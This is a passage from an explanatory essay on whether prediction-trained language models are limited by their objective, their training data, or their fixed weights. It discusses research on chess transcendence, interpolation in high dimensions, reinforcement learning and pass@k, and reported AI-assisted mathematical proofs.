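The training objective is a better guide to how a model goes wrong than to what it can do. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues argue that a language model's weaknesses can be predicted from the task it was trained to perform. They expect a model trained to predict text to do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text and when the task is common on the internet, even where neither should matter.

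One task was to decode a shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 turns "hello" into "uryyb" and is often used online to hide spoilers. A shift of 12 is no harder for anyone following the rule, but it is much rarer.

Errors that favour common words make sense for a good predictor whose calculations are unreliable. Suppose a model has partly decoded a word, and the decoding so far favours the correct reading over another by 4 to 1. If the other reading is 100 times as common in that kind of sentence, the prediction that minimises expected loss favours the wrong reading by 25 to 1. A system that decoded every letter with certainty would have no reason to consider how common the word is.

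McCoy and colleagues confirmed the pattern in several models. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) checked whether it survived further training by repeating some of the tests on o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to write a chain of thought. On shift ciphers, o1 got 92% right when the answers were the most likely text and 47% when they were the least likely. The effect of a task being rare had shrunk much more. Earlier models did far better at forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters, but o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters.

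The rarity of a task still had some effect. The model used many more tokens on the second-letter acronyms than on the ordinary ones. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", the model did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

These scores describe a model from September 2024 and shouldn't be read as limits on current ones. The direction of the errors is a more lasting finding, because McCoy and colleagues derived it from the training objective before they ran the tests. They suggest that a component that doesn't rely on probabilistic judgement, such as a module that runs Python code, might remove the problem. A short program decodes an unlikely sentence as easily as a likely one. They also point out that the same reasoning can make the models look more impressive, since it is remarkable that a next-word predictor can decode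 ciphers at all.

So the objective supports only limited predictions. When a model is unsure, its mistakes will lean towards likely text, and it may fail to distinguish two situations that call for the same prediction. But we can't infer from these predictions how often the model is unsure or which procedure it uses.

A sceptic who argues that a model cannot do X because it was trained only to predict would have to show that doing X would not have lowered the loss, or that the network lacked the capacity for it. This is sometimes possible, as with a network trained on the paths of planets. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, so representing the mass would barely lower the loss. It is much harder to show this for text. When a sentence ends with the answer to a sum, working out the sum lowers the loss, and the same is true of working out the last line of a proof or the output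 printed below a program.

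## Whether the training data set a ceiling

A popular argument for a limit starts from the fact that people wrote nearly all the text that base models learn from. A model that fitted this text perfectly would write just as those people do, mistakes included, so it could be at most as able as they are, and a model with a worse fit would be less able. On this view, neither a larger network nor a lower loss can make a model more able than the people who wrote its training text. The argument is about models trained purely by prediction, since training on feedback adds information that the text doesn't contain.

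The argument assumes that predicting a text is no harder than writing it. It also treats many writers as if they were one.

### Multiplying and factoring

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes, such as "3599, 59, 61". The writer could pick the primes first and multiply them, but a model predicting the line from left to right has to get from 3599 to 59. If it can't factor and can predict only that a two-digit prime comes next, it has to spread its probability over 21 candidates, for a loss of about 4.4 bits. A model that can factor has a loss close to zero. The training objective therefore rewards an ability that the writer of the line didn't need.

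Cao and Vempala's prompt about the prime factors of 49990139543 has the same structure. A program that composes whole sentences can reproduce such text exactly. They prove that, if factoring is as hard as it seems, the output of any efficient model that writes one token at a time will have a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the real text once the numbers are long enough, where a distance of 1 means no overlap.

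Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, a model has to anticipate findings that researchers had to run an experiment to get. A writer may spend days on a passage that a model has to predict token by token. A good predictor also has to anticipate mistakes that people make without seeing them coming. He compares such a predictor to an actress who works out which mistakes her character would make and can play them convincingly without being prone to them herself.

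One reply to the post accepted that the prediction task has no ceiling at the human level, but objected to inferring a system's abilities from the difficulty of its task. Offering you a million dollars to prove a famous conjecture in the next five minutes gives you a very hard task and a strong incentive, but it doesn't make you any cleverer. Similarly, predicting everything that reaches the eye would require understanding most of the observable universe, yet brains manage with much less. Any real predictor has limited computation and does best to use it where it lowers the loss most. Predicting someone's random slips would take a lot of computation and lower the loss very little.

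Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to rebut the claim that a system trained to imitate people can't come to exceed them. A commenter restated this as the point that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches the human level. The two sides agree on this narrower claim but differ over whether it is informative to call the model's task "harder than being an actual human". The critic seems right that it isn't, because which task is harder depends on how well each has to be done. The loss can keep falling after a model has matched its sources, but how far a particular network gets depends on its size, its data and what gradient descent finds. For example, the loss rewards factoring numbers of any length, but no known method would let a model factor very long ones.

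A model can also be better than people at predicting text but worse at the things they write about. "Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction" is the title of a 2022 paper that Cao and Vempala cite, and the models of that year were still worse than people at many tasks.

### Pooling the choices of many players

A model can also outperform each of its sources just because there are many of them. Suppose many chess players face positions with nine possible moves. Each player chooses the best move 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other eight at random. A model that fits their games perfectly assigns the best move a probability of 60% and each other move 5%.

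How well the program plays depends on its rule for choosing moves. If it draws moves in proportion to these probabilities, it finds the best move 60% of the time, like the players. If it always takes the most likely move, it is right every time, although nobody in the data ever played that well. A setting called the temperature, τ, covers the cases in between. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1, so τ = 1 changes nothing. The probability of the best move rises to about 95% at τ = 0.5 and 99.96% at τ = 0.25.

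*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model that fits its sources perfectly and samples from its probabilities unchanged can't beat the best of them, because its expected score is the average of theirs. The ceiling argument therefore holds in this setting, though the proof assumes that every source is equally likely to have supplied any given example. The paper also proves that if always choosing the likeliest move would make the model better than every source, sampling at a low enough temperature would too. A single source is enough if its errors are random, so a model trained on only one player from the example would outplay that player.

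The likeliest-move rule fails when many players make the same mistake. Suppose that a quarter of the positions contain a trap, where 60% of the players choose the same bad move and only 30% find the best one. In the other positions 70% find the best move, so the players still average 60%. The rule fails in every position with a trap, so the model is right 75% of the time instead of always. If more than half of the positions contained traps, it would do worse than the players it learned from. The rule fails in the same way on any question where most people share a misconception, because the most common answer is wrong even if a few experts know the right one.

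### Learning from weak chess players

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on games from Lichess, a free chess server. They trained transformers with 50 million weights on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received the written record of each game, one character at a time, with no picture of the board, no rules and no ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels, whose strength the researchers had measured on the same server. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

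At a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always plays the most likely move, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached roughly 1500. A player rated 500 points above another can expect to score about 95% against them. At a temperature of 1, neither model outperformed the players it was trained on. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't outperform them at any temperature.

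The researchers' explanation is that weak players' errors are more scattered. A player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player with random mistakes added, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. Consistent with this explanation, they found that moves varied less as the rating limit rose, in positions that occurred often enough to compare. This evidence is indirect, because varied moves aren't necessarily independent errors.

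The real models were also far from the ideal pool in the example. For the model limited to 1000, lowering the temperature raised agreement with Stockfish's first choice from about 23% of positions to about 30%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by 2.15 percentage points on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. In a separate test, lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. Zhang and colleagues say that these improvements come from removing errors and are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

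Later chess models suggest that the quality of the sources still matters. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a transformer with 210 million weights on about a billion games between players rated 1800 or higher. Playing its most likely legal move, it reached 1837 on a scale based on Stockfish. That scale differs from Lichess ratings, so we can't tell from this result whether the model played better than its sources. Further training on games between players rated at least 2200 raised its rating to 1890. Badanin reports that a transformer of similar size, trained on Stockfish's evaluations instead of human games, reached a Lichess rating of 2895. These scales also differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the human games limited the first model more than its design did.

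A model that plays weakly may still contain what it needs to play well. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network trained to predict the moves of people at a chosen rating. They collected more than a million positions in which it blunders at the lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones. Simple probes could read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from its internal state with about 96% accuracy, and this accuracy was almost the same at every setting. When the researchers retrained only the output layer, the network went from choosing the best move 14.4% of the time in the lowest rating band to 82.8%, on positions it hadn't trained on.

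This is much like Yudkowsky's actress, who knows more than her character. But Maia-2 had also learned from the games of stronger players, and the researchers chose positions that it could already solve at a higher skill setting. So the experiment shows that imitating a beginner needn't erase what a network has learned about better play, but not that Maia-2 had learned more than its best sources knew.

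### Facts that no single writer knew

Real writers don't cover every subject equally, although the proof of the ceiling assumed that they do. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer every question in their own field correctly and every question in the other's field wrongly. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 50%. If the lawyer wrote 90% of the texts about law and the cryptographer wrote 90% of those about cryptography, a model that samples from its learned probabilities scores 90%. It doesn't need a low temperature to beat both writers, because the expert in each field wrote most of the training texts about it.

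Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this and other routes with invented facts about fictional people and places. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote the training text. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, a model that always gave its most likely answer was right more than 80% of the time. When the experts wrote mainly about what they knew and there were enough of them, accuracy came close to 100%, even though each expert knew just 1% of the facts.

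In the hardest test, the model had to answer questions that no expert could. One expert might know a person's birthplace, and another might know the mayor of that city, but neither could name the mayor of the person's birthplace. The model's training data included such two-step questions only where one expert knew both facts. The model answered 34% of the new questions correctly, compared with 20% for the better of two simple guessing strategies. When it wrote down the intermediate fact first, it answered more than 60% correctly.

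The model got nearly all of the single facts right, so its failures came from combining them. Abreu and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which the gap between recalling facts and combining them was no smaller in larger models. In their own results, the model still outperformed all its sources on these questions, since each source would have scored zero. They add that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

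### Between the examples and beyond them

People who call a network a fitted function often add that it can only interpolate. When each input is a single number, interpolation means estimating a value between known points, and extrapolation means estimating one beyond them. With more dimensions, the usual definition relies on the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the data points. For pins on a board, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Estimating the value at a new input is interpolation if the input lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside.

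By that definition, networks that work with images almost never interpolate. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in more than about 100 dimensions a new input almost never falls inside the hull. A rough calculation shows why. With 1,000 training images, the chance that a new image is brighter or darker than all of them at a given pixel is 2 in 1,001, or about 0.2%. Images of handwritten digits often have 784 pixels. If the pixels varied independently, the chance of this happening at one or more of them would be about 79%, and one such pixel is enough to put the image outside the hull. An image can also lie outside the hull when every pixel is within the range seen in training.

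For points spread evenly through a ball with d dimensions, the number of examples needed before a new point is likely to fall inside the hull grows roughly as 2^(d/2) ÷ d. At 100 dimensions, that is about 10 trillion. Balestriero and colleagues then looked at the 512 numbers with which a trained network represents each image, and took only a few of them at a time. These are the shares of new images that fell inside the hull:

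| Numbers used | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR) | Photographs (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

Networks label such images well anyway, so being outside the hull does not mean failure.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes what follows from this. For example, each point in a set on a circle lies outside the hull of the others, because the hull is a polygon with its corners on the circle, but along the circle each point lies between two neighbours. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the 128-unit last internal layer of small image networks and found that four to eight dimensions were enough to keep their accuracy. In those dimensions, most new images fell inside the hull. The better networks needed fewer dimensions, and their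 accuracy depended more on how close an image was to the training examples than on whether it was inside the hull.

The claim that networks only interpolate is therefore false of raw inputs. It may well be true of a network's internal representation, at least in these image networks, but as with DeLong's account of language models, that doesn't set a limit, because training determines which inputs count as close.

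*Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously in High Dimensions* reports that as inputs become less like the training data, networks' predictions tend towards a constant, which is often close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. A network that does this has in effect stopped using the input. This is a limit, and researchers have to measure how far from the training data it begins.

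### Unfamiliar boards

Chess is well suited to testing a model on unfamiliar problems, because a program can check whether any move is legal. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the moves that Stockfish chose in about 525 million positions. They had first removed every board where a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three white queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on these kinds of boards and on stranger ones.

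| Boards | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards with 3 to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network's grasp of the rules carried over to unusual boards much better than its skill did. It usually played legal moves on a board with ten knights, which a network that had only stored boards and answers would not be expected to do. It chose well among the legal moves in unfamiliar puzzles, but its choices on the boards full of knights were close to useless. The figure for shuffled starting positions understates its skill, because many opening moves are about equally good.

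Full games also gave mixed results. In Chess960, where the pieces start in a shuffled order, the network had a Lichess rating of 1571, about the same as its 1550 in standard chess. But against five weak versions of Stockfish, it placed fifth out of six, down from third in standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings and patterns, so shuffling the pieces hurts them as well as the network, while Stockfish searches for good moves as it does in standard chess.

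The network did worst in Horde, a variant where White has 36 pawns and no king. About 96% of its moves were legal, and it won 107 of 500 games, but it came last. It did better as Black, which wins by capturing all the pawns, than as White, which still wins by checkmate.

Longer problems are another kind of unfamiliar input. A network trained on five-digit sums may or may not handle ten-digit ones. Mészáros and colleagues describe a 2023 conjecture that transformers handle longer inputs when the task can be solved by a short program made of operations natural to a transformer. If that is right, the length of the training examples isn't a ceiling in itself, though only some procedures will carry over to longer inputs. Mészáros and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which leading reasoning models often failed on simplified versions of tasks they otherwise did well. The models had probably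 memorised a strategy for the usual versions, so they failed to generalise even to easier problems.

### What a lower loss buys

The blog post *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* makes a different case for a ceiling. It grants that networks trained by prediction form abstractions, but argues that the loss rewards learning every pattern in the data, whether or not anyone cares about it. A model trained on all recorded chess games would learn to play well, but also to play badly, to copy each player's style and to favour the openings that were popular in the 1960s. Those records take up several gigabytes, while the chess engine Stockfish fits into 3 or 4 megabytes, so the post estimates that the useful part is less than a thousandth of the whole.

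The pooling example supports some of this. Guessing evenly among nine moves gives a loss of about 3.17 bits. A model that has learned the players' probabilities, 60% for the best move and 5% for each of the others, has a loss of about 2.17 bits. Learning which move is best and how often players find it therefore reduces the loss by one bit. Any further improvement has to come from predicting who will make which mistake. Doing this perfectly would remove the remaining 2.17 bits without making the model play any better.

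The comparison of file sizes proves less. Stockfish searches through huge numbers of positions, so it can manage with less stored knowledge than a network that answers immediately. Irrelevant detail also takes up capacity and computing time, but it doesn't remove what is useful, as Maia-2 shows. The post itself mentions that a language model may play better if the prompt tells it to be Magnus Carlsen, one of the strongest players in history. Having to learn irrelevant detail makes prediction an inefficient way to acquire a skill, which is a serious practical objection, but it doesn't set a limit on how skilled the model can become.

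The post argues for a stronger claim by citing the no-free-lunch theorem, which it interprets to mean that a model can improve on one class of problems only by getting worse on others. A small example shows what such theorems establish. Suppose a rule assigns "yes" or "no" to each of four inputs, and a learner sees the answers for three of them. Two rules fit those answers, one with "yes" for the fourth input and one with "no", so whatever the learner answers is right under one rule and wrong under the other. Every learner therefore gets the unseen input right half the time, averaged over all 16 possible rules.

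The general theorems extend this to larger problems by showing that all learning methods, including people's, do equally well on inputs they haven't seen, averaged over all possible target functions. That average gives equal weight to every conceivable function, and nearly all of those have no pattern. In a world with regularities, a method that favours simple rules can do better on chess, law and medicine together, and do worse only on patternless problems that nobody needs to solve. Abreu and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Goldblum and others arguing that neural networks do favour solutions with short descriptions. The theorems imply that learning requires some such bias, but not that a model must get worse at one useful subject to improve at another.

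The post ends with a testable forecast that newer models trained by prediction will improve very little at unfamiliar games as complex as chess, even as their scores on the usual benchmarks rise. The poor results in Horde fit this forecast, but they come from one network of one size, so they can't show a trend. Testing current chatbots wouldn't settle the question either, because their developers train them further after the prediction stage. A fair test would need a series of base models of increasing size and games that don't appear in their training text.

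## Training that goes beyond predicting a fixed dataset

The argument's second premise, that training chose a model's weights only to minimise loss on a dataset, is true of a base model but not of the chatbots and agents people use now. To make those, developers train the base model's weights further by scoring what the model itself writes, and the scores add information that the dataset never contained.

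### From instruction examples to checked answers

Post-training usually starts with instruction examples, each pairing a request with a good response. The model learns to predict the response one token at a time, with the same cross-entropy loss as before. It is still predicting a fixed dataset, though a much smaller one that developers have chosen to show the behaviour they want.

In reinforcement learning from human ratings, the model writes several answers to a request, and people say which they prefer. People can't rate millions of answers, so developers usually train a second network to predict their preferences. Developers then adjust the model's weights so that it writes answers that the second network scores highly. The score applies to the whole answer, so there is no correct next token at this stage.

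On some tasks, software can score a model's answers. In the usual setup, described by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a maths solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise, and code earns 1 if it passes a set of tests. Training then raises the average reward. Developers need problems and a way to check the answers, but nobody has to write out solutions. Models that write long chains of thought, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, got much of their skill at maths and programming from this method.

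Training a model to earn rewards can lead it to assign different probabilities than training it to predict. In the earlier example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the best predictor gives "heads" a probability of 70% and has a loss of 0.88 bits. If the model instead earns a point whenever the word it picks matches the toss, those probabilities earn it a point 58% of the time. Giving "heads" 99% earns it a point almost 70% of the time, but raises its loss as a predictor to about 2 bits. Reward training would push the model towards the 99% policy. Its outputs would still be probabilities, but they would no longer estimate how often each word comes next in the text.

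### Four attempts at a multiplication

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the problem 17 × 24. One is correct and earns a reward of 1, and the other three earn 0. A common training method gives each attempt a score called the advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

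| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58, total 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 20 × 24 = 480, minus 62, total 418 | 0 | −0.58 |
| About 388 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training makes the tokens of the first attempt more likely and those of the other three less likely, in proportion to the advantages. This is crude, because the second attempt opens with the same correct step as the first, and the update makes that step more likely in one attempt and less likely in the other. Over many problems and attempts, the steps that tend to lead to right answers become more likely.

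The model's attempts are new training data that no person wrote. Only the problem and its answer, 408, came from outside the model. In the next round, the model makes its attempts with the adjusted weights, so the training data change as the model changes.

If all four attempts fail, the average reward is 0 and so is every advantage. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model learns nothing from such a problem, although problems just beyond its reach are the ones it most needs to learn from. Self-play in games such as Go avoids this difficulty because one side always wins. Lin cites AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from self-play without human games. A fitted network therefore doesn't need a human dataset, at least when the rules of a game supply the score.

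### Whether a chatbot is still a next-token predictor

Kelsey Piper, replying to Tyler Austin Harper in The Argument, argues that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are not simply next-token predictors, because training a predictor is only the first step in making them and post-training follows. To show what the first step produces, she typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, a base model. It continued the sentence with "and the first president ever to resign under fire" and more invented history. When she added "answer in iambic pentameter", GPT-2 didn't follow the instruction but continued the text with a story about a Mrs Taylor and her old documents. A current chatbot wrote a poem about Rutherford B. Hayes, who was president that year.

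The demonstration shows why a predictor of internet text makes a poor assistant. But GPT-2 is also small and old, as Piper acknowledges, so her comparison mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of size. A larger base model can often answer questions if the prompt contains a sample dialogue, as Shanahan explained. The example is far from enough to support Piper's further claim that almost all of the intelligent behaviour comes from work done after the prediction stage.

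One reader commented below the article that language models are next-token predictors at every stage. The reader wrote that fine-tuning shifts the distribution of predictions and that almost all the information is already in the base model. Piper had tried to answer this kind of objection in advance by asking a chatbot for grammatical text that was very hard to predict, which it supplied. That example doesn't help her much, since surprising text is the likely continuation of such a request.

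Lin's distinction between the pretraining objective and the deployed system helps reconcile the reader's view with Piper's. The reader is right about the mechanism, since each pass through a chatbot's network still yields a probability for every possible next token, but the pretraining objective doesn't determine what the finished system can do, as Piper argues. Post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it can't be removed like a filter to reveal an unchanged predictor.

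The deployed system also includes the software around the network. Lin reports that giving GPT-4 retrieved documents improved its accuracy on a test of current facts by 32.6% to 49%, without changing its weights. GeneGPT, which lets a language model query genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without tools scored between 0 and 0.44. In both systems the model still produces every output by choosing the next token, but some of those tokens are commands that fetch information the model didn't have.

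The reader's remaining claim is that nearly all the information is in the base model. That is an empirical question, and researchers have debated a version of it since 2025.

### Success within k attempts

Yue and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning with checkable rewards gives a model new abilities or only makes it use old ones more often. They measured this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

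A made-up test with two problems shows how training can improve pass@1 and damage pass@256:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First problem, one attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Second problem, one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average, one attempt | 6% | 45% |
| Average, 256 attempts | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. A check on two problems suggested that the base model was quite likely to produce the trained model's solutions itself.

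Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 maths questions that it seldom got right, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. Writing a program that passes a full set of tests by luck is even harder than guessing a maths answer. Training on solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast, raised the success rate at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement learning methods of the time did not extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model, but left open whether much longer training would.

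Other researchers have seen the same crossover. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning mainly reweights solutions the model could already produce. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its result "decisive", but its experiment cost about three dollars, and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, which would be one problem on a test of 30.

Even if the conclusion is right, it still matters what counts as an ability. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model has a capability only if it reliably succeeds when it tries, and one success in 256 attempts is not reliable. By that standard, going from 2% to 90% on a problem is a gain in capability, even if every solution was already possible. Someone with an automatic checker could pick out the one good attempt in 256, but a user who gets a single answer and has no way to check it could not.

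Reliability matters even more in long tasks such as the Tower of Hanoi, where one wrong step ruins the attempt. Training that only makes a model more reliable at steps it can already do can therefore let it complete tasks that the base model would not have completed in any realistic number of attempts.

### When reinforcement learning adds something

The fall in pass@256 may also be a side effect of training for too long. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that if a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of solving it within 256 is almost exactly 1. Further practice on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied. In an experiment with a 7-billion-weight model, over three quarters of the training, one-attempt success on two sets of maths problems rose only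 from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total fell. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on harder tests. This required a scoring rule that, unlike the one in the multiplication example, penalises wrong attempts even when the whole group fails. Their final method made modest gains. It raised pass@256 on a 2025 mathematics competition from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30, and stayed within half a percentage point of the base model on the other three tests.

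A cleaner test uses skills the researchers invented, so nobody has to guess what the base model already knew. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model made-up operations on strings of text, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined them. The model learned to solve combinations it had not seen, including longer ones than any in its reinforcement training. The skill also carried over to a different task once the model knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced neither result. Yuan and colleagues think the pessimistic results came from tests where the base model already did well given enough attempts, which left little for training to add.

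*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning can build new combinations of skills, but only from component skills that the model has already mastered. In *Select and Improve* (2026), however, models that knew the separate skills didn't get better at combining them through reinforcement learning unless earlier training had included some examples of combining.

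Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a likely reason for the disagreement. Her experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, with 10 counting as 0. Applied in that order, they turn 47192 into 71924 and then 01924. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 test problems that mixed the two, even with 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning left two of the models at zero and raised the third, a Gemma model, to about 48%. The training records show that it improved because it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, which gave the method correct answers to reward.

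Qu also gave the models a few worked combinations before reinforcement learning. These are the results for the model Qwen3-1.7B:

| Worked combinations | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 64 attempts, before | 64 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

With 100 examples, reinforcement learning greatly increased the number of problems the model could solve within 64 attempts, so it did more than make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. With 300, it mainly improved reliability. Qu concludes that nobody can tell whether reinforcement learning creates abilities without first specifying what the base model could do. Her models are small and the task is artificial, but the explanation also fits the larger experiments. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026),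 reinforcement learning raised success within 32 attempts when it started directly from a partly trained base model. When the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning improved only its reliability.

The main requirement therefore seems to be that the model sometimes succeeds, even if rarely. If it never does, developers can supply easier problems, partial credit or a few solutions from elsewhere. Cai and colleagues supplied solutions, giving models about 20 from a teacher in each of three rounds. Success within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions added new information, so this isn't evidence for reinforcement learning alone. But it does show that a model may need only a little outside help to keep improving after it stops learning from its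 own attempts.

### Proofs that no training text contained

Famous unsolved problems test the claim about data more directly, because no training text can contain a proof that nobody has found. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

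The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

Alpöge and Claude both made essential contributions. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. He replaced the technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet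 an expert in the parts it worked out. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that many mathematicians see the proof as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines discover things that neither could have found alone.

In September, as Scientific American reported, an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, and Lean confirmed that proof too. Another example, from theoretical computer science, is the bound an OpenAI model proved on circuits that check a list for repeated items.

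These results refute the claim that systems built on fitted networks cannot go beyond what their data contain. Every proof derives its conclusion from accepted starting points by accepted steps, so a sceptic who objects that these proofs only recombine definitions and methods from the training text could say the same of any proof. If everything that follows from known mathematics counts as contained in the data, then being confined to the data doesn't rule out any provable theorem.

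The results don't show what a pure predictor could do. Claude and OpenAI's models had been through post-training, and Lean could reject a faulty step even if it looked convincing. Human direction probably mattered too. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, though the attempt produced a new result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. Alpöge chose the approach used in the later success, and nobody has separated his contribution from the effects of further training or more computing time. A test of prediction alone would give a base model the same problem without reward training, a proof checker or a mathematician's guidance, and none of these proofs was produced that way.

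## What a network with fixed weights can still learn

All the training described so far, including reinforcement learning, ends before people start using the model, and its weights stay the same from then on. This is the argument's third premise, and it is true of nearly every deployed language model. Fixed weights don't imply that a model can't learn anything new, though many people infer that they do.

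### Three senses of "fixed"

A machine with a fixed mechanism can still have memory and change its behaviour. For example, a ticket machine that charges three coins responds differently to the third coin because it has counted the first two.

| Sense of "fixed" | Is it true of a deployed chatbot? |
|---|---|
| The weights don't change | Yes, until the developer releases a new version |
| The behaviour doesn't change | No, it depends on the text the model receives |
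| The system keeps no memory | Not within a conversation, and afterwards only if the software saves nothing |

People sometimes call language models "stateless", and Lin points out that this should mean only that the weights don't change during use. A chatbot can still hold information in the context, which is all the text the model receives for its current reply, including the conversation so far. It can also hold information in storage outside the model, such as user profiles and saved notes, from which the software can copy passages into the context.

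Suppose a user explains that a "grelb" is a receipt with no date on it. The model can then pick out the grelbs in a pile of receipts, although its training data never contained the word and its weights have not changed. When the conversation ends, the definition is lost unless the software has saved it.

### Learning by a rule that never changes

A rule can stay the same while its results improve, provided that its input includes past examples. For example, the rule "output the average of the readings so far" can be used with a slightly unreliable bathroom scale. If a suitcase weighs 10 kg and the readings are 12, 9, 11 and 8, the rule outputs 12, then 10.5, then about 10.7, then 10. The estimate doesn't improve at every step, but if the scale's errors are independent, the estimate's typical error falls with the square root of the number of readings, so after 100 readings it is a tenth of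 what it was after one. Given readings for a different suitcase, the same rule learns a different weight.

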